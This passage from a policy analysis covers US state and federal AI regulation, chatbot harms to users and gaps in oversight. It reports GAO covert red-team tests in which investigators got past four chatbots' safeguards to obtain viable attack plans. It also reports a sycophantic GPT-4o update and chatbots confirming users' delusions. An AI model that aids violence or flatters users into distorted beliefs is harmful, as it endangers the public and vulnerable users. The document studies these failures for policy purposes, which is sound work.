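A bare moratorium would have faced a legal challenge as well. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress can regulate companies but can't order a state legislature to pass or not to pass laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to strike down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. Congress could probably avoid the problem by imposing federal duties on developers, or by giving them a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines.

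The proposals since then have been narrower:

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Displaces state law only where it conflicts with the act | Senate draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Displaces state laws on how developers build models, for three years | House draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Displaces only less stringent state laws | Outline, November 2026 |
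| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Senate bill, announced 3 December 2026 |

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026. In his order, Trump had told the framework's drafters not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. That exception limits only what the White House proposes to Congress, so the Justice Department could still challenge a child-safety law in court.

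Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act a month before their FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how models were deployed and used, and kept their laws on privacy, civil rights and child sexual abuse material. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and labour unions and consumer advocates quickly rejected it.

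It isn't always clear whether a rule concerns development or use. New York's new law forbids chatbots from flattering minors. A developer might argue that flattery comes from training, so the state is regulating how companies build models. New York would reply that it regulates only the product a child uses, and that the developer can add a filter instead of retraining. New York has the better argument, but a developer whose filter worked badly would have some reason to challenge the law in court.

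The latest frontier bills avoid much of this by setting a federal minimum. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, which Lau and colleagues describe, courts would still have to decide what makes a state law "less stringent". If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker, but California also gives whistleblowers a right to sue. A judge could compare the laws one provision at a time or as a whole, and it would help if Congress specified which.

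Republicans may still get broader preemption in exchange for their votes, since Senate negotiators were considering a draft in the autumn that would override state AI laws. But Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have less reason to accept it.

### The case for one national rule

Trump has warned that with 50 sets of rules, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules." The concern is reasonable because a developer that can't make a separate model for each state may follow the strictest law everywhere. People in Texas would then live with choices made by legislators they didn't elect. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worries that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom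 adds that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws.

The White House also says a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups. This argument has little force against the frontier laws, which spare small companies the heavier duties, but it is much more persuasive against the chatbot laws, most of which apply equally to a ten-person company and to OpenAI.

Opponents of state rules also have a constitutional argument that doesn't require Congress to act. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred a doctrine, called the "dormant" commerce clause, that states may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden trade between states too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside companies alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In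 its Colorado case, xAI argued that the state's law failed this test and reached too far, since it applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms affected were outside California, so large effects elsewhere are not enough to defeat a law.

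Davis Wright Tremaine suggests asking whether a developer can comply in one state without changing its product everywhere. A company can usually estimate a user's location from an internet address, so it can give New York's teenagers a restricted chatbot without changing the version it offers in Texas. A state law dictating how developers train a model would be more vulnerable to challenge, because users in every state share the same weights. SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit, but a challenge on these grounds would probably fail because it mainly requires documents, and publishing a report for Californians places little burden on anyone in Ohio.

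### 15 days and 72 hours

The usual example of conflict between the state frontier laws is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. CCIA, a technology industry association, contrasted California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours. It also complained that the two states defined catastrophe differently, but it was referring to an earlier version of New York's law, and that difference no longer exists.

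Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the two states now define an incident identically. The remaining differences are how long the reporting deadline is and when it starts. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it.

In the earlier example of an incident on 1 March 2027, the developer could report to both states by New York's deadline and meet California's at least 12 days early. California requires the report to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

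A developer that reports an incident to both states within three days gives up the extra time California allows. With 15 days, its engineers could find the cause before telling anyone, while a report written in three days may turn out to be wrong. New York lets the developer amend its report later, which removes most of this problem. If the developer only suspects an incident, it can tell California that the report is preliminary. It could also use the extra time and report to California later, but it would then have to explain to California's officials why New York's heard first.

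In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a similar conflict between federal and state law. Federal rules let growers pick avocados that California considered too unripe to sell. The Court found that growers could comply with both sets of rules by leaving the fruit on the tree until it met both standards. One state's law can't preempt another's, so a true contradiction between California and New York law would have to be settled under the commerce clause or by Congress.

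State laws would contradict each other if one required what another prohibited and a company could not treat the two states' residents differently. The three frontier laws contain no obvious example of this. Their differences do mean extra forms, fees and legal advice. If California adopts the 48-hour deadline its experts recommended in November, developers may start working to that deadline everywhere. They could fairly complain about who chose the deadline, but they could still meet it.

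### The case for state rules

The best argument for keeping the state laws is that no federal rules would replace them. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, states might have been unable to enforce SB 53 or the chatbot laws until 2035, and Congress would have put no duties on developers in their place. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). State officials who want federal rules may still want to keep their own.

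States can also act faster and learn from one another. Illinois added an independent audit to California's template, so from 2028 other legislators will be able to see whether the audits find anything. New York instead rewrote its law to match California's within about three months of signing it. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a "remarkably rapid" case of California setting the pattern. METR (2026) found the two laws so similar that its guide to AI regulation doesn't discuss New York's separately.

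This similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork. It also weakens the claim that states are running useful experiments, because legislators can't learn much about the alternatives from three near-copies of one law. The chatbot laws vary more, so legislators should learn more from them, but complying with them also costs companies more.

Federal pressure has not stopped states from regulating AI so far. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were passing more targeted laws six months after Trump's order. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, describes state interest in regulating AI as bipartisan. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress in 2027, after Democrats won full control of six more state governments.

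### The invented release

The hypothetical developer should assume that every state law already in force will still apply when it launches on 1 February 2027. The December 2025 order gives it no defence if California or New York sues, and Congress is unlikely to pass a preemption statute before then.

If a law like the Great American AI Act passed later in the year, the developer might face one frontier framework and one 15-day reporting deadline instead of three sets of rules. It would still need its suicide protocol and age checks, because those concern how the chatbot is used. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive as the stronger rule. The developer would be wise to build its reporting process around 72 hours now, since relaxing a fast process later would be much easier than speeding up a slow one during an emergency.

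## Gaps in the oversight of consumer chatbots

Even if all the state laws survive, they leave out much of the harm that people report from chatbots. The frontier laws cover catastrophes, and the strictest chatbot laws protect children. An adult whose chatbot encourages a delusion or gives bad advice about chest pain usually has only general law to rely on, and officials may never hear about the incident.

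### Harm to one person at a time

No frontier AI law requires a developer to assess whether its chatbot worsens a user's psychosis or replaces the user's friends. California and New York require suicide protocols that protect adults too, but these protocols don't cover delusions, dependence or medical mistakes.

How much this matters depends on how often such harm happens, and the available figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the suicide figure to 900 million weekly users to get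 about 1.35 million people a week. If the hypothetical developer's chatbot had 5 million weekly users and the same rates, about 7,500 would indicate possible suicidal plans or intent each week, and about 3,500 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These people may be in distress, but the chatbot may not have caused it, and a good reply could help them. The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors. If 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it will flag about 17 people, about 10 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

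*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by Anthropic researchers, looked at the chatbot's side of the conversation. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, Claude did something like confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Transcripts rarely show what happened next, but in 0.048% the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. These averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations concerned software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude.

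*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall et al., 2026) reports a smaller number from hospital records. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. The researchers suggest that their figure converges with OpenAI's, but a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years is hard to compare with a share of users in one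 week.

The evidence on dependence is mixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who kept using it heavily for company reported lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. But the effects were very small, nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and unhappy people may use companions more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is better designed to show cause. In that three-week experiment, people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day did not become significantly lonelier than people who played word games, but three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

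The available evidence on chatbots' medical advice comes from written scenarios. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the scenarios that physicians considered emergencies. Nobody knows how many real users have stayed at home after such advice.

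Serious harm therefore seems rare in any one conversation. With hundreds of millions of users, it could still affect many thousands of people.

Many of these users have no better source of help. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 40% of American adolescents with major depression in 2023 received no treatment. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people because they are free, always available and don't judge. A new rule that led companies to end every conversation about sadness would leave some people worse off.

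Some critics want regulators to cover these harms whatever the user's age. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes clinical, design and regulatory measures. A modest step would be to require large developers to add personal harm to the risks they already have to assess and report. The paperwork would cost little, but agreeing on what counts as a harmful reply would be hard. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged its chatbot's answers for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A rule would have to focus on replies that nearly every clinician would reject, such as one confirming a user's belief that the neighbours are stealing their thoughts.

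### No required test before launch

No federal rule requires a developer to test a general chatbot for these harms before releasing it. A drug company, by contrast, must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with controlled trials in patients, that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA's requirements for medical devices increase with risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Most Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need approval based on clinical evidence.

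Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, subject to some exemptions. If the hypothetical developer advertised its chatbot as "a friendly voice after a hard day", the FDA's rules would almost certainly not apply. Advertising that it "treats depression" would make it a medical device. The claim "helps you manage anxiety" is harder to classify, because anxiety can be an everyday feeling or a disorder, and the FDA is lenient with low-risk wellness products.

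Oversight of a chatbot depends much more on what the company claims for it than on how people use it. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health service lets users connect their medical records. The company says the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that disclaimer helps keep it outside the FDA's rules.

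A start-up that openly offers therapy has to prepare for FDA review, while a general assistant can give the same advice to far more people without it. This gives companies a reason to claim less, but it doesn't make their chatbots any safer. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain AI but none that uses generative AI, and commercial chatbots don't fall under its oversight. Even openly therapeutic products can reach patients without authorisation through a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which the FDA exempts some companies from review before sale while they collect data on real patients. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

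In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It would rank them by how independently the software acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes two questions that also matter for ordinary chatbots: how to assess a conversation that starts with general information and ends by directing the patient to do something, and whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the advice any less directive. The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify, and asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is monitored more closely afterwards.

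The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, will not close this gap soon. The FDA describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. An analysis by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), points out that the paper does not settle when a generative AI function is a device. The FDA published a similar paper on other AI devices in 2019, and key guidance took several more years.

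Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by November. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. Business groups are more cautious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

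The Chamber's warning is more convincing for ordinary chatbots than for devices. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial, but a developer could easily replace a chatbot's model before a 12-week trial ends. Treating every assistant as a Class III device would probably remove most of them from the market, including many that help people.

Simulated conversations are a more practical test. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than they handled indirect signs of an eating disorder in a similar test.

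If two clinicians, each paid $150 an hour, both spent 15 minutes reading each of the 300 conversations, reviewing one version of a chatbot would cost $22,500, or about six minutes of the hypothetical developer's revenue. A ten-person company that updated its chatbot every two weeks would pay $585,000 a year, which might be more than it earns. Legislators could limit the duty to chatbots with, for example, a million monthly users, but a small companion app may be riskier for each user than a large assistant.

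A pass would also be limited evidence of safety, because some harms develop too slowly for a role play of 15 turns to reproduce. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbots, describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI identifies long conversations as a weak point of its own safeguards. A required test would still catch crude failures before the public encountered them, and that seems worth $22,500 for a company of any size.

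### Changes after launch

A chatbot can behave very differently after an update even if its model keeps the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Moen (2026), in *is it safe to talk to chatgpt about your mental health?*, quotes the reason for the withdrawal, which was that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable".

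OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Other developers could easily make the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's feedback data that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

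Concern about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations, some with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In the Vanderbilt study, 24 of the 28 cases appeared in patients' records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Chatbots also became much more popular in that period, so neither fact shows that the model caused the harm.

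Updates can also make a chatbot much safer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that revisions to GPT-5 between August and October 2025 raised its score on a set of difficult mental health conversations from 0.273 to 0.926 and its score for emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. heise online's *ChatGPT* described the revised GPT-5 as not an entirely new model. A later update could lower the scores by as much, and users might not find out.

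No American law appears to have required OpenAI to give notice of the April 2025 update. If a developer released a similar one in August 2027, the rules now on the books would apply as follows:

| Rule | Would it cover a much more flattering update? | Would it require notice? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Only above the computing threshold, and only if the developer's own criteria make the update a substantial modification | A public report, but mainly about catastrophic risk |
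| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the update made the model much better at hacking | No, because the scheme is voluntary |
| California SB 243 | Yes, but only its rules on suicide and self-harm are relevant | No |
| Adam's Law | Yes, if children use the chatbot and the update materially changes its performance | A risk assessment beforehand, rather than an announcement |
| New York Article 48 | Yes, for minors and users of unchecked age | No, but it bans flattering them |
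| Federal Trade Commission Act | Only if the update makes a public claim misleading | Only as a way of correcting the claim |

An adult who relies on a chatbot every night therefore has no clear right to know that the way it responds has changed. The hypothetical developer could replace its model in March without telling adult users how the new one responds to delusions.

However, if every update came with a notice, people would soon dismiss the notices without reading them. A waiting period would be worse, because it would also delay fixes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days, though no law required it to, and its October 2025 revision would have helped fewer people if its release had been delayed for months.

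Device law offers a compromise. The maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new authorisation for each of those changes. A chatbot developer could similarly commit to rerunning a fixed set of tests after each update and publishing the scores, with advance notice required only if a score fell by more than an agreed amount. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, so the largest companies may already be doing much of this testing.

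Small companies that rent a model may not know that it has changed. The FDA is asking device makers how contracts and technical controls could help them detect such changes. Requiring developers to warn their business customers about changes would cost little and would help every product built on the model.

### Missing records of harm

Nobody in government systematically collects reports of ordinary harm from chatbots. A medical device maker generally must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Chatbot developers have no equivalent duty. The frontier laws require them to report only far rarer incidents, and California's yearly reports will count crisis referrals, not injuries.

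A Canadian organisation, the Human Line Project, has done some of this work instead. By June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo, it had gathered almost 450 accounts from 31 countries of people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson estimates that about 5% of the cases began with someone looking for therapy. If that is typical, rules for products that offer therapy would miss most such cases. But people choose whether to send in their stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such cases are or what a typical one looks like.

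Researchers outside the companies also have very little usage data. One team analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people to study how delusions develop and concluded that the user and the chatbot both contribute, but the sample is too small to calculate how often this happens. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, likewise found that estimates of the effects of generative AI as a whole vary widely because data are lacking, as quoted in FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI’s human, environmental risks*.

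Counting deaths also would not show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers its users' risk of suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who use it differently.

There are serious objections to collecting more information. Chat logs contain some of the most private things people write, and a database of them would attract thieves as well as researchers. People can already complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. A company that has to report every problem it finds may also stop looking, which would be unfair to companies that already publish figures.

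A narrow duty would avoid much of this. Companies could report deaths, hospital admissions and acts of violence when they have good reason to think a chatbot contributed, without sending the conversations themselves. They could also publish yearly rates of harmful replies, measured by a common method so that outsiders could compare companies. Sharma and colleagues classified their 1.5 million conversations without researchers reading individual users' chats, so such statistics need not expose anyone. An agency that received 10,000 reports a year and spent four hours on each would need about 22 full-time staff.

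The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs has recommended that the veterans' health service add AI risks to its patient safety programmes and train staff to report AI-related safety events. If the service follows this advice, officials could learn about mistakes that chatbots make in veterans' hospitals, but not about the same mistakes made by consumer chatbots that patients use at home.

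### The GAO's tests of released chatbots

Developers can also launch a chatbot with safeguards that a determined person can get past, and no federal law requires anyone to check for this. On 18 November 2026, the GAO published the results of covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about causing mass casualties and two to one about damaging the economy by attacking the electrical grid.

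All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans largely viable.

CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one of the plans had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls. The GAO also accepted that the details were not novel and that much of the material was available online. It was concerned that work that might have taken weeks or months had taken hours.

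That comparison is the weakest part of the report, because the GAO did not give the same tasks to people using only a search engine. Anthropic objected that without such a baseline, nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. It also accepted that the tests were too few for statistical significance, captured a single point in time and could not show which chatbot was safest. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT.

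All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives. Google pointed out that the GAO had tested earlier models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, moderates users differently and considers paid American accounts like the GAO's lower risk. Paid accounts may be lower risk on average, but an attacker can easily get one.

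Even with these limits, the tests show that investigators could defeat the safeguards of four of the most widely used chatbots within a day. Another test makes it less likely that the GAO was just lucky. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a late 2025 study in which ten chatbots gave actionable help in roughly 75% of responses to users who appeared to be planning violence. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, while Perplexity assisted in all of its responses. A company's choices evidently make a large difference, so it would be wrong to treat such failures as unavoidable.

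The frontier laws would probably not cover either of the GAO's scenarios. A conventional attack planned with a chatbot's advice falls outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, no matter how many people die. Negligence law might apply afterwards, and OpenAI already faces lawsuits over shootings.

The GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products, not a federal agency. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports to the police about illegal activity. The first two would burden users as well as companies, since stricter filters also block requests from novelists, engineers and worried parents. Reporting to the police could do more harm if companies passed on every violent conversation.

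Regular independent tests of released chatbots would have fewer side effects. CAISI could run them, but it has a small budget and depends on companies' cooperation. The tests would also have to be much faster than the GAO's audit, which lasted from December 2025 to October 2026. By the time the results were public, OpenAI was already using a newer model. Covert testers would also need legal protection, since developers' terms usually forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and one of the four companies suspended an investigator's account after testing ended.
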